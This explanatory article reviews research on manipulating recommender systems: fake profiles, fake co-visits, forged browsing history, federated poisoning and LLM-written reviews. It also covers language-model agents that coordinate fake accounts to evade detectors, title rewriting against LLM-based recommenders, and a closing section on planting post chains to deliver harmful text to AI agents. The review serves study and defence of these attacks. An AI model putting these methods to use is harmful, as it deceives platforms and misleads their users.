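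The attacker needs many trials to do this. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, lists low data efficiency and unstable learning as the weaknesses of such methods. It also describes a related attack, CopyAttack, which uses spy accounts to check what the system recommends after each injection. On a live platform, every trial would require creating more fake activity and waiting for the recommendations to change, and the operator could see the failed trials as well as the successful ones.

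*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that develops fake profiles in a simulator. The program tests them on recommenders that the attacker has trained, using influence functions to estimate their effects without retraining the recommenders each time. The attacker then uses only the finished profiles on the real system. In tests on two data sets and four recommendation models, these profiles were more effective than those produced by existing methods.

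### From the copy to the real system

A surrogate model is an attacker's copy of the recommender under attack, which is called the victim. An attack "transfers" if profiles designed for the surrogate also work on the victim. Most attackers would build the surrogate from genuine users' ratings or clicks. In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) instead build one that estimates which items the victim treats as close to each other, then use the profiles that work against the surrogate to attack the victim.

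In the earlier attacks that Tang and colleagues reviewed, the surrogate and the victim were the same model. Such a test shows the most an attack could achieve, but gives little evidence of what an outsider could do. Tang's team ran a harder test on Gowalla, a data set of places people visited, with about 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. They added 131 fake users (1%), whose profiles they calculated using WRMF, a matrix factorization model that handles clicks and visits. They then trained each victim from scratch on the real and fake data together.

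The table gives the percentage of users who had at least one of five target venues in their top 50. Popular venues are the top 5% by number of visits, and unpopular ones are the bottom half.

| Victim | Popular targets, before | Popular targets, after | Unpopular targets, before | Unpopular targets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF, same type as the surrogate | 10.1 | 14.1 | 0.05 | 1.83 |
| NCF, a neural network | 11.8 | 12.5 | 0.18 | 1.75 |
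| Mult-VAE, a neural network that reconstructs whole user histories | 9.6 | 16.8 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| Item-based neighbours | 15.0 | 25.5 | 0.69 | 1.94 |

The attack transferred to every victim model, but its effect varied widely. It raised the exposure of popular targets by 10.6 percentage points with item-based filtering, which works quite differently from the surrogate, but by less than one point with NCF.

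Tang and colleagues' conclusion that unpopular items are harder to promote is compatible with the earlier evidence that rarely rated items are the easiest to move. In the one-number example, an item with few raters moves a long way, but an unpopular venue may start thousands of places below the top 50. Most unpopular targets gained fewer percentage points than popular ones, but their exposure to WRMF users rose more than thirtyfold, and with NCF they gained more percentage points than popular targets did.

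### Preparing for an unknown victim

Xie and colleagues argue that attacks like this one fit the surrogate model too closely. Their method, SharpAP, adds a step between retraining the surrogate and adjusting the fake profiles. It shifts the surrogate's parameters, within a small fixed distance, in the direction that weakens the attack most, and then improves the profiles against the shifted model. Profiles that still work against that model should depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities. The extra step added about 4% to the running time of Tang and colleagues' attack.

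They tested five victim models on MovieLens data with 6,014 users and 60 fake accounts, again with WRMF as the surrogate. BPR is a form of matrix factorization that learns from pairs of items, one of which the user chose. LightGCN, SGL and SimGCL pass information along a network that links users to the items they chose. The figures are the percentage of genuine users with at least one of five target items in their top 20 recommendations, averaged over ten runs.

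| Victim | No attack | Hand-made random profiles | Tang and colleagues' attack | The same attack with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14 | 6.20 | 7.43 | 7.83 |
| BPR | 2.94 | 2.96 | 3.33 | 4.34 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.16 | 4.91 | 6.42 |
| SGL | 1.71 | 1.75 | 1.96 | 2.29 |
| SimGCL | 1.52 | 1.59 | 2.03 | 2.34 |

SharpAP raises the hit ratio by about 30% on BPR and 5% on WRMF compared with the attack it modifies, and the WRMF gain is no larger than the variation between runs. This fits the method's purpose of helping when the victim differs from the surrogate. Xie and colleagues report larger gains, 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF, because they compare SharpAP with no attack.

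The random profiles had almost no effect here, whereas in the two studies that Shams and Leith cite, standard profiles did nearly as well as optimised ones. One likely reason is that choosing films well matters more when each fake account can only click, and on no more than 38 films. Lam and Riedl's bots, by contrast, could rate every film in the catalogue and match its average rating.

The results look weaker on a larger data set. Xie and colleagues also used Amazon book data with 52,643 users and 91,599 books, adding 526 fake accounts, or 1% of the number of users. When SharpAP was used against WRMF, the hit ratio rose from 0.16% to 0.19%, or from about 85 people to about 102. The attacker therefore needed roughly 30 fake accounts for each additional person reached. On MovieLens, the same attack reached about 100 more people with 60 accounts.

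Xie and colleagues also argue mathematically that SharpAP should transfer, assuming that the victim's learned numbers lie within a small distance of the surrogate's. That assumption is doubtful for factorization models. Rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two models can make identical predictions with very different numbers. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the mathematical argument.

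### Using a second item as a bridge

All these tests use fake accounts equal to about 1% of users. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to use only a tenth or a twentieth as many. Its attack also promotes a second item, the trigger, which the intended audience is more likely to accept. The attacker uses the fake accounts to choose both the trigger and the target, so the recommender learns to associate the two, and some of the trigger's appeal passes to the target. For example, a publisher might link an unknown fantasy novel to a series that fantasy readers already like.

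To find a trigger, the program runs one round of optimisation for each candidate and picks the item whose promotion loss falls the most. Checking all 20,679 books in one data set took about three hours and 24 minutes, while checking only the 500 most popular took just over eight minutes and kept about 95% of the effect. The program then adjusts the fake profiles to promote the trigger and the target together, weighting them equally.

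The test used data from Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, Steam games and MovieLens. The attacker saw only half of the users, while the victim models trained on all of them. The surrogate model was WRMF, and the victim models were WRMF, Mult-VAE and ItemAE, a neural network that learns from the item columns of the user-item matrix. The baseline was Tang and colleagues' attack.

On the book data, with WRMF as the victim and an attack size of 0.05%, the baseline never got the target into anyone's top 20. IndirectAD got it into the top 20 of 0.38% of the intended audience, and 1.14% at an attack size of 0.1%. Mao and colleagues calculated attack size as a percentage of the users the attacker could see, who were half of the total, so these attacks used five and ten fake accounts. The reported percentages are all whole multiples of 1 in 1,050, so the audience probably had about 1,050 members,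 of whom four saw the target in the smaller attack and twelve in the larger. Per fake account, IndirectAD was much more effective than SharpAP was on its larger set of Amazon books.

That test targeted a cluster of people with similar tastes. When Mao and colleagues targeted a random third of users instead, the smaller attack reached 0.012% of them against WRMF, or less than one person on average. Against Mult-VAE it reached 0.33%, compared with 0.03% for the baseline. Random users have less similar tastes, so it is harder to find one trigger that appeals to all of them.

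Other results suggest that chance plays a large part at this scale. In a separate test on the book data with random users, the baseline reached 0.153% and IndirectAD 0.186%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. A version in which only some of the fake accounts chose both items did better, reaching up to 0.273%. On MovieLens, where 0.05% means a single fake account, the attack seemed to raise WRMF's hit ratio from 5.8% to 6.2%. But Mao and colleagues give two figures for the same model with no attack, 5.4% and 5.8%, and these differ by even more.

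The experiment is good evidence that an attacker with few accounts should link the target to something the audience already likes, but it does not show that 0.05% is generally enough.

### What the experiments take for granted

The attacks differ widely in what the attacker knows:

| Attack | Data the attacker has | Knowledge of the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | All ratings | Algorithm and settings |
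| PoisonRec | Very little | None, but the attacker sees a reward after each attempt |
| Tang and colleagues, on Gowalla | All genuine training data | None |
| SharpAP | All genuine training data | None |
| IndirectAD | The records of half the users | None |

An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm may still need a lot of private information. Tang and colleagues justify their assumption by pointing to public reviews on Amazon and public follower lists on Twitter (now X). But public reviews don't include the purchases and page views that a shop can also use, so a surrogate trained on reviews may differ from the real system in both data and design. Mao and colleagues warn that attacks developed on a surrogate may work less well against the real system if the surrogate was trained on data from an unrelated service.

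The transfer tests also train the victim on the fake profiles before measuring the result. A real service might exclude very new accounts, give more weight to recent activity, or update an existing model instead of training a new one, and any of these could change how much the fakes count. Timing also matters, since in the one-number example five fakes lose most of their effect if 90 more people consider the item average before the next retraining. Promotion could attract genuine fans, which might make the effect last, but these experiments measure recommendations at one moment and don't track what users do next.

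Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle. Xie and colleagues ran Tang and colleagues' attack on the 6,014 MovieLens users in under eight minutes with one graphics processor. If the time grew in proportion to the number of users, as their cost formula implies, an attack on a service with 100 million users would take about three months on the same hardware. An attacker could shorten that by renting more processors or working from a sample.

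The number of accounts an attacker needs is harder to judge, because it may depend more on how many genuine users have rated the target than on the size of the service. None of the transfer experiments tested this by enlarging the service while keeping the number of genuine users who rated the target the same.

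## Can clicks, visits and hijacked accounts be used instead of ratings?

Many shops and video sites use visits to build a list of what "people who viewed this also viewed". If the site counts visits by people who have not logged in, an outsider can change the list without writing a fake profile or opening an account. Attackers can also send false signals from real people's accounts. In systems that train partly on users' phones, they can tamper with the training.

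### How joint visits become recommendations

A joint visit, or co-visit, occurs when someone looks at two items in the same session. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, give the usual formula for the similarity of items *i* and *j*:

*s*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢⱼ / *f*(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of joint visits, *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are the total visits to each item, and *f* corrects for popularity, since the most popular items would otherwise appear beside everything. For *f*, YouTube's published system used the product of the two totals, and Amazon's used the square root of that product. The page for item *i* then lists the items most similar to it.

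In an invented example, a video about baking bread has room beside it for three suggestions. YouTube's formula compares every candidate with this same video, so the ranking depends only on each candidate's joint visits with it divided by the candidate's own views.

| Candidate | Own views | Joint visits with the bread video | Joint visits ÷ own views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourdough guide | 2,000 | 300 | 0.15 |
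| Pizza dough | 6,000 | 600 | 0.10 |
| Oven review | 4,000 | 200 | 0.05 |
| Pop song | 900,000 | 1,800 | 0.002 |
| Advert for a mixer | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The mixer's maker wants to take third place from the oven review. Each fake joint visit adds one to the advert's joint visits and one to its views. Six fake visits are enough, because 6/106 is about 0.057. Under the square-root formula, the maker would need 38.

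YouTube partly guarded against this by leaving out videos with very few views. If the minimum is 500, the advert needs 400 fake visits instead of six. But it has to pass the minimum only once, so getting it recommended beside a second video with equally strong competition would take only 27 more. As with ratings, little-known items are the easiest to manipulate. A video that already had 10,000 genuine views, none from people who also watched the bread video, would need 527 fake visits.

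Item-based filtering resisted general-purpose fake profiles fairly well, but a fake joint visit strengthens exactly the pair of items the attacker chooses.

### Where to spend a limited number of visits

Yang and colleagues assumed that an attacker can make only a limited number of fake visits before running out of money or being detected. Each page where the target might appear requires a certain number of fake visits and receives a certain share of all visits to the site. An optimisation program picks the set of pages with the largest combined share of visits that stays within the attacker's limit. In simulations with 100,000 items, this worked better than starting with the most popular pages or choosing pages at random.

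Demoting an item takes more effort than promoting one. The attacker can't delete genuine joint visits, so they can only remove an item from a list by lifting several lower-ranked items above it.

The simulations also compared three levels of attacker knowledge. An insider might know every joint-visit count and the minimum number of views. An outsider on YouTube could see the recommendation lists and each video's view count, while an outsider on Amazon or eBay could see only the lists. Attackers who saw only the lists still achieved almost a third of the insider's effect, because they could add visits gradually and watch how the lists changed.

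Yang and colleagues then spent three weeks testing the method on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, using one ordinary computer. On each service they tried to promote 20 items and demote 20 others. On average, each promoted YouTube video appeared beside more than 200 other videos, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 others, although each list had only three slots. On LinkedIn, a promoted person appeared in about 15 more lists than before.

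The attack worked less well on eBay, which hid its view counts and appeared to give much more weight to registered users. Amazon showed view-based lists only for products with few recent sales. For other products it used purchases, which are expensive to fake.

These figures count lists and don't measure viewers or sales. Each target appeared beside YouTube videos that had more than 600,000 views in total, but those views came before the attack. The researchers also avoided very popular videos, which would have needed more fake visits than they could make.

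The results are too old to be good evidence about today's services. Google had already described a deep-learning recommender for YouTube by then, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it. The underlying tactic has lasted longer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at Alibaba, describe it in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* as a common fraud on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Organised groups click on both popular products and a poor-quality one so that the recommender links them. This is called the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, and Li, Li and colleagues (2021) presented the first detection method designed for it in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*. Other behavioural signals can be abused in similar ways, such as through fake music streams or mass blocking and reporting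 on Twitter.

One defence Yang and colleagues proposed was to show a range of views instead of an exact count. In simulation, ranges 2,000 views wide reduced the attack's effect by about 40%.

### Polluting a real person's history

Profile pollution changes a site's data about one person, rather than about its items as fake visits do. Xing, Meng and colleagues showed in *Take This Personally* (2013) that an unrelated website could pollute the profile of anyone who opened one of its pages.

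The attack relied on how browsers handled logins. Once someone had logged in to YouTube, the browser attached proof of identity to every request it sent there, including requests triggered by a page on another site. A hostile page could therefore make YouTube record a view the visitor never made. This technique, called cross-site request forgery, required no stolen password or browser flaw.

At the time, YouTube showed 20 to 40 suggestions beside each video, at most two of them based on the viewer's history. Xing and colleagues forged the viewing histories of new accounts to promote videos from 100 existing channels, and the promoted videos took both history-based places every time. They also promoted a video of their own, after volunteers had watched it together with a second video. These viewings, fewer than 70 for each video, created a link between the two that the forged history could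 exploit.

Real viewing histories gave some protection against the attack. Of 22 volunteers with long histories, 14 saw a promoted video beside each of the next three videos they watched. Longer histories tended to dilute the false views, but one account with almost 3,500 earlier views still showed promoted videos nearly 80% of the time. This part of the study promoted only one channel, so the success rate might differ for others.

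On Amazon, the pollution attack got best-selling products into a visitor's recommendations about 78% of the time. It did worse with obscure products, probably because few customers had bought them with other products. Pollution exploits connections between items that the recommender has already learned, so an attacker with an unknown product has to create those connections first.

The researchers also tested the attack on Google's personalised search. Forged searches moved 371 of 846 first-page results up by at least one place, but the effect lasted at most ten minutes or four further searches. On YouTube the effect could probably last longer, since videos watched two weeks earlier still influenced the suggestions.

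### Why identity checks miss it, and what has changed

Requiring a phone number or proof of purchase makes fake accounts more expensive, but it doesn't stop a forged view, which comes from the account of a real person who has already passed the check. The operator can't simply delete the account either, since its owner is the victim. The attack is hard to scale because each victim has to open the hostile page, and it changes only that person's recommendations.

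A site can block forged requests by accepting only those that carry a secret code from its own pages. But Xing and colleagues pointed out that the site can then no longer learn from what its users do elsewhere on the web.

Browsers have since closed much of this route. Sites recognise logged-in users by small files called cookies. In 2020 Chrome began withholding cookies by default from most requests triggered by other sites, and Safari began blocking third-party cookies altogether. But Chrome lets services opt out, and those that want to log views from players embedded on other sites have a reason to do so.

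*Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (2022) lists malware and web injection, which means altering web pages on their way to the user, as other ways to tamper with a user's profile. Encrypted connections have made web injection much harder, but neither encryption nor cookie rules stop malware on the user's device.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) argue in *RecAD* that attacks on real users' histories are unsuitable for large-scale use because platforms tie accounts to email addresses and phones. This is a good argument about stolen passwords, but it is weaker for malware, which can act from the phone the platform trusts.

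### When polluted histories become training data

*Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) separates pollution, which affects a system while it makes recommendations, from poisoning, which affects it during training. The two can overlap, because a service that retrains on its users' histories will also learn from the forged entries in them.

Su, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Potent but Stealthy*, designed an attack around this overlap. A program replaces a few entries in some real users' histories with the target item, choosing positions where the surrounding items differ from it. The retrained model then associates the target with many different tastes and recommends it more widely. A second part of the program limits how much each history changes, to make the attack harder to detect.

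Su and colleagues present this attack as more practical than creating large numbers of fake accounts. It needs fewer accounts, but it is not necessarily easier, because it needs much deeper access to each one. The attacker must be able to overwrite past behaviour, whereas the forged requests of 2013 could only add to it. The attacker must also know the model's design or build a good surrogate.

### Recommenders trained on users' devices

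A federated recommender is designed to keep histories private. Each user's history and own vector stay on their device. The server sends the item vectors and other shared parts of the model to users' devices. Each device trains them on its owner's history and sends back the changes. The server combines these into a new version and repeats the process.

When devices send changes to item vectors, an attacker's device can send any numbers, whether or not a real history could have produced them, while a fake profile on an ordinary service can contain only actions the service allows, such as a click or a rating of 5. Suppose four honest users' phones send changes of −0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for one entry in an item's vector, and an attacker's phone sends 4.1. The average change is 0.8, but it would have been −0.025 without the attacker.

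Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Spattack*, asked whether an attacker could use this to reach one group of users without affecting the rest. In their example, a seller of dietary supplements wants to reach older people, identified by their interest in medicines and walking sticks. The attacker sees only the shared model and the malicious devices, never anyone's history.

Spattack first creates two sets of fake user vectors. It fits one set to items the target group likes and the other to randomly chosen items, and pushes the two sets apart. The malicious devices then send changes that move the promoted item's vector towards the first set and away from the second. They also make the item resemble others the group likes. Without these refinements, the basic method reached nobody in either of the two data sets Yan and colleagues tested it on.

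The table gives the percentage of users who had the promoted item in their top five or top ten.

| Data set | Malicious devices | Target group, top 5 | Other users, top 5 | Other users, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 943 users | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | 0.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Steam games, 3,753 users | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

Spattack needed about two malicious devices on the smaller MovieLens set and about six on the larger. An older attack, A-hum, also reached the whole target group every time, but on the larger set it put the item in every other user's top five too. Spattack therefore improves on A-hum by targeting more precisely, not by reaching more of the target group.

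Even with that precision, the promoted film reached far more people outside the target group than inside it in the smaller MovieLens set. The group had only seven members, while 6.3% of the other users is about 59 people and 38.4% is about 359. The attack would still be hard to notice from the overall quality of recommendations, which barely changed.

As one defence, the server can take the median of the suggested changes instead of the average. In the five-phone example the median is 0, so the malicious phone has no effect. This stopped Spattack on both MovieLens sets, but it made recommendations noticeably worse because the server ignored most of what honest devices had learned. The median defence no longer worked once 1% or more of devices were malicious. Another defence, Bulyan, sometimes strengthened the attack by filtering out honest changes to items that few people had used.

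These results all come from simulations with films and games. Yan and colleagues defined each target group by items picked at random from fairly popular ones, and real groups, such as older shoppers, may be easier or harder to separate from everyone else. In *RecAD*, Wang and colleagues described attacks on federated recommenders as still theoretical in 2023 and wrote that companies had not yet put the approach into practice.

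## What do language models change for attackers and for recommenders?

Besides numerical data such as ratings, clicks and device updates, platforms collect reviews, product descriptions and photographs. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, can write much of this material for an attacker in seconds. Some recommenders now use language models too, so the wording of a product's title can affect how often the system recommends it. Some people also let software agents built on language models browse and "like" things for them, so the user an attacker wants to influence may be a program.

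Researchers tested the attacks in this section on stored data sets or a simulated platform, not on deployed services.

### Reviews to match the ratings

RAGAN, the attack in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, writes a review for every fake rating. It starts from real users' profiles, giving priority to users with long histories who have rated items similar to the target but not the target itself. A neural network reconstructs each profile, and RAGAN keeps the ratings that changed least, so the fake user's ratings follow a real user's habits. It then adds the top rating for the target.

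For each item it rates, the program finds products with similar photographs and collects real reviews of them with the same star rating. It gives Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial language model, three detailed reviews as examples, along with the item's name, picture and description. It also picks a writing style at random to vary the reviews, so one account may write like an expert and another like a bargain hunter. One sample review, apparently by an elderly guitarist, praises a guitar stand because it folds up easily.

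RAGAN uses two other models to adjust its fake profiles. It adjusts them to promote the target in a surrogate recommender that takes reviews as input, and to evade a detector designed to distinguish fake profiles from real ones.

The main test used Amazon reviews of musical instruments, with 1,429 users and 900 products. The attack size was 3% of users, or about 43 fake accounts with roughly seven ratings each. R-Trojan, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, used GPT-2, a much older language model, to write its reviews. The table shows the percentage of users who had the target in their top ten recommendations after each attack.

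| Victim | Hand-made random profiles | Leg-UP | R-Trojan | RAGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 26.5 | 46.8 | 55.3 | 63.1 |
| NCF | 15.0 | 24.4 | 33.8 | 42.1 |
| LightGCN | 6.0 | 14.4 | 18.6 | 25.7 |

The paper gives no figures for these victims before the attack, so the table is a better guide to how the attacks compare than to how much each one achieved. All three victims ignore reviews, so RAGAN's text can have helped only indirectly, by giving the surrogate more information for improving the fake ratings. The figure for WRMF fell from 63.1% to 46.7% without the surrogate's guidance, but only to 55.8% without the example reviews.

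Review text directly affects DeepCoNN, a recommender that learns from reviews. Before the attack, the target item was in no user's top ten. With an attack size of 0.5%, or about seven accounts, RAGAN put the item in the top ten for 33.2% of users, compared with 12.2% for R-Trojan. At 3%, the figures were 56.2% and 39.9%, so RAGAN's better writing helped most when the attacker had few accounts. RAGAN also needed less data than many earlier attacks. With access to only half of the users' records, it still reached 52.1% at the 3% attack size.

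The evidence that RAGAN is hard to detect is weaker. In the paper's plots, fake profiles mix with real ones, but the plots use features from the same detector that RAGAN was trained to evade. The other test measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. RAGAN's reviews had lower perplexity than R-Trojan's, which suggests that they are fluent, but machine-written text is often fluent, so this doesn't show that they would pass as human. The paper does not test RAGAN against an independent detector or propose a defence.

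The larger attack needed only about 300 reviews, which a few paid writers could also have produced. The language model mainly makes the reviews cheap enough to tailor to every product and vary between accounts.

### Plausible personal details

Some recommenders also use a person's age, gender or occupation, and a fake profile without these details may be less effective or easier to spot. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) adds these details to fake profiles without a language model. Wang and Du copy sets of attributes from real users and train a neural network to generate ratings that suit each set. A second network checks whether the ratings and attributes belong together, and they use a surrogate recommender to measure how well the profiles promote the target.

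They added 50 fake users to the 943 in the small MovieLens data set, a relatively large attack of about 5%. Before the attack, none of their five target films was in any user's top five. For the most successful target, the best version of the attack reached 60.6% of users, compared with 29.9% for a version based on Leg-UP.

The results depended heavily on the recommender's design. In another test, the attack reached 13.4% of users when the recommender merged ratings and attributes before making a prediction, but only 0.5% when attributes also fed directly into the prediction. The second design relied less on the attacker's ratings. The profiles had no useful effect on recommenders that used ratings alone.

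Wang and Du tested two detectors. One starts from a few known fake accounts and spreads suspicion to others through the items they share. It found fewer than a fifth of the fakes in most of the tests on the most successful target. The other scores each account by how unusual it is. A random fake account of theirs scored higher than a random real one only 26% to 30% of the time (an AUROC of 0.26 to 0.30), compared with 50% for guessing.

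These low values mean that the detector consistently rated fake accounts as more ordinary than real people. The paper interprets them as a sign of stealth, but an operator who noticed the pattern could reverse the ranking and turn 0.26 into 0.74. Imitating the average user too closely may make fake profiles easy to recognise.

### Fake users that work as a team

Fake profiles written by a language model can still resemble one another if every account follows the same instructions. AGAS, the system in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, varies what the accounts do over time. One language model coordinates the language-model agents that run the fake accounts. In each round, the coordinator decides which accounts will test the recommender's response, rate ordinary items to look normal, promote the target, or do nothing.

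The coordinator bases these decisions on simple scores for each account's trust and risk. An account gains trust when it rates an item within one point of the item's average and gains risk when its rating is further away. It loses some of that risk while inactive. To promote the target, the coordinator prefers accounts with high trust and low risk. It also averages five warning signs for the whole group, including the share of actions the platform rejects and the overlap between the accounts' choices. If the average rises, the coordinator can slow the campaign or replace suspicious accounts.

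The coordinator learns about the recommender only from the lists its own accounts receive. If rating the target directly doesn't improve its position, the coordinator treats the recommender as one that passes information along a network of users and items, as LightGCN does. The accounts then also rate "bridge" items, which are popular with real users who are already connected to the target.

Tests of AGAS covered six public data sets. On the small MovieLens set, a matrix factorization model put unpopular target films in the top ten for 0.18% of test users before any attack. Hand-made random profiles raised this to 0.41%. AgentAttack, in which a language model chooses from a library of ready-made profiles, raised it to 1.36%, and AGAS raised it to 4.0%. On Amazon data, AGAS raised the figure from 0.04% to 1.6%. The effect grew steadily as the attack size increased from 0.5% to 3%.

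AGAS's nearly threefold lead over AgentAttack may not be typical. In a separate comparison of language models, AGAS reached 4.15% and AgentAttack 3.52% when both used Claude Opus 4.5, a lead of about 18%. AGAS still reached 2.24% with Gemma 2 2B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, so an attacker doesn't need access to the most capable models.

AGAS took about 24 minutes to get a target into the top ten, while some earlier methods needed hours of training. But these are computing times from an offline experiment. The researchers allowed AGAS 18 rounds, which would take more than two weeks on a service that updated its recommendations once a day.

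Five published detectors caught only 30% to 35% of AGAS's accounts on the small MovieLens set, compared with 74% to 89% of AgentAttack's. Their overall accuracy against AGAS was 36% to 40%. The reported figures imply that about half of the profiles in this test were fake, so random guessing would have been more accurate. As in Wang and Du's test, the detectors may have rated fake profiles as less suspicious than real ones, and a platform could learn to reverse those ratings. However, AGAS is designed to respond when a platform starts rejecting its actions. The paper recommends defences that can handle a changing campaign but doesn't develop one.

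### Changing the title instead of adding users

A recommender built on a language model can turn a person's history into text. Its system prompt, a hidden instruction, might have the model predict the next game someone will buy from the titles of the last few they bought. Titles then affect the recommendations directly, and sellers can usually write their own titles without any fake accounts.

*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker could exploit this without seeing the model or its instruction. Its method, PUDA, first guesses the instruction. A language model drafts instructions that could connect examples of users' histories to the items that came next. PUDA scores the drafts, combines and varies the best ones, and repeats this until the score stops improving. It then uses the best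 draft to train a small surrogate model on 20% of the interaction data and the victim's answers to a limited number of queries.

Next, the language model that drafted the instructions rewrites the target's title in the style of items that are popular or that the surrogate often recommends. Similarity limits keep the new title close in meaning to the old one. PUDA also adds fake users with histories that link the target to popular items. These fake users number 2% of the genuine users.

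One target was an eyebrow pencil whose title described it as waterproof and soft grey. PUDA rearranged these details and added the weight and the phrase "Long-Wearing". A shop would have trouble telling this from the copywriting many sellers do to attract human customers. The rewrite could also stay within the similarity limits even if the pencil isn't long-wearing.

The clearest evidence about the effect of text alone comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested older methods that make small changes to titles, without adding fake users. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, DeepWordBug introduces typing errors, and PuncAttack inserts punctuation. The table gives the percentage of users who had one of the unpopular target items in their top 50 after the victim trained on the altered titles.

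| Attack | Beauty products | Books | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032 | 0 | 0.084 |
| TextFooler, title only | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.106 |
| DeepWordBug, title only | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.127 |
| PuncAttack, title only | 0.024 | 0.066 | 0.127 |
| PUDA, title and fake users | 0.093 | 0.066 | 0.164 |

A new title can therefore change recommendations without any fake users, but the effects here were tiny and sometimes negative. In the book data, 0.066% of the 6,031 users is about four people. PUDA used roughly 120 fake accounts on that data and did no better than stray punctuation. On the beauty data, about 800 fake accounts and a new title raised the number of people reached from about 13 to 37.

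In PUDA's tests, the targets appeared in some lists even without fake users, and adding fake users made them appear more often. These results suggest that a secret instruction is not enough to protect a recommender, but they don't show that a seller could gain much by rewriting a title. Zhao and colleagues did not test any defences.

### Text and pictures together

Some recommenders combine an item's text with its picture, which makes them harder to manipulate through either one alone. If an attacker changes only a jacket's description, the photograph limits how far the system's combined representation of the jacket can move. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by changing both the text and the picture so that they move the representation in the same direction.

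The attack program picks best-sellers in the target's category and averages their representations. It uses publicly available models as a surrogate to identify the words and parts of the picture that most affect the target's combined representation. It then adjusts the picture and the text in turn, checking after each round which parts matter most, until the target's representation is close enough to the average. The attacker posts the altered material through compromised accounts, as a customer might post a review with a photograph, and adds the target to those accounts' histories.

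Guan and colleagues mainly attacked VIP5, a recommender built on a small language model. In the test on Amazon clothing data, the attacker controlled about 39 of the 39,387 accounts (0.1%). The researchers added the parts of the attack one at a time to measure their effects. The figures are the percentage of test users whose top 10 or top 20 recommendations included the target.

| What the attacker changes | Top 10 | Top 20 |
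|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Account histories only | 3.3 | 26.7 |
| Histories and pictures | 8.8 | 41.7 |
| Histories, pictures and text, adjusted separately | 16.5 | 56.2 |
| Histories, pictures and text, adjusted together | 26.0 | 71.7 |

Coordinating the changes clearly helped, but more than a third of the top-20 effect came from the account histories alone, so the attack still depends on false behaviour as well as altered content. With 0.7% of accounts (about 276), the target reached the top five for 85% of users. Recommendations of other items stayed about as accurate as before.

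The experiment changed the numerical features that a vision model extracts from a picture, but a real attacker would have the harder task of creating an image file that produces those features.

Guan and colleagues also tested three defences. A filter for unusual histories left the top-20 figure at 71.7%, and a method that targets rare words lowered it to 68.2%. A method that standardises text lowered the top-20 figure to 71.0% but increased the target's top-five exposure from 11.6% to 14.8%. None of the three examined images, so it remains unclear how well a defence that checked both text and images would work.

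### When the user is software

An agent that manages someone's social media account reads a feed and decides which posts to like. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) studies how an attacker could use the recommender to deliver harmful text to such an agent. Other studies of attacks on these agents often assume that the text has already reached them.

They used a simplified version of OASIS, a simulated social platform. Its feed compares texts rather than users, so it is closer to content-based filtering than to collaborative filtering. Each post gets the score

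similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts)

The system takes the 100 posts with the highest scores and shows the agent ten of them at random. The attacker reads the user's public biography and plants a chain of posts. The first posts match the biography closely, and each later stage matches it a little less. If the agent likes the early posts, its likes raise the scores of the later ones.

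Suppose the agent's recent likes are all planted posts with a similarity of 0.75 to the profile. The weakest genuine post in the top 100 has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and 0.60 to the recent likes.

| Post | Similarity to profile | Similarity to recent likes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine post | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| Next planted post in the chain | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| Planted post from much further along | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.08 |

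Without the likes, the genuine post would rank above both planted ones. The likes lift the next post in the chain into the top 100, but not a post from much further along, so the attacker has to move in small steps.

There is also a limit to how far the chain can go. Let *c* be the genuine post's similarity to the profile and *s* the similarity of the planted posts. If each planted post is almost identical to the ones the agent has just liked, it scores about 2*s*. The paper's analysis gives the genuine post a score of *c*(1 + *cs*). The planted post wins only if

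*s* ≥ *c* / (2 − *c*²)

The limit is about 0.59 for *c* = 0.80 and 0.76 for *c* = 0.90, so an attacker has less room when many genuine posts match the user's interests.

In each round the agent sees ten posts chosen at random from the top 100, so the attacker needs several posts at each stage. With five planted posts in the top 100, the agent has about a 42% chance of seeing at least one in a given round.

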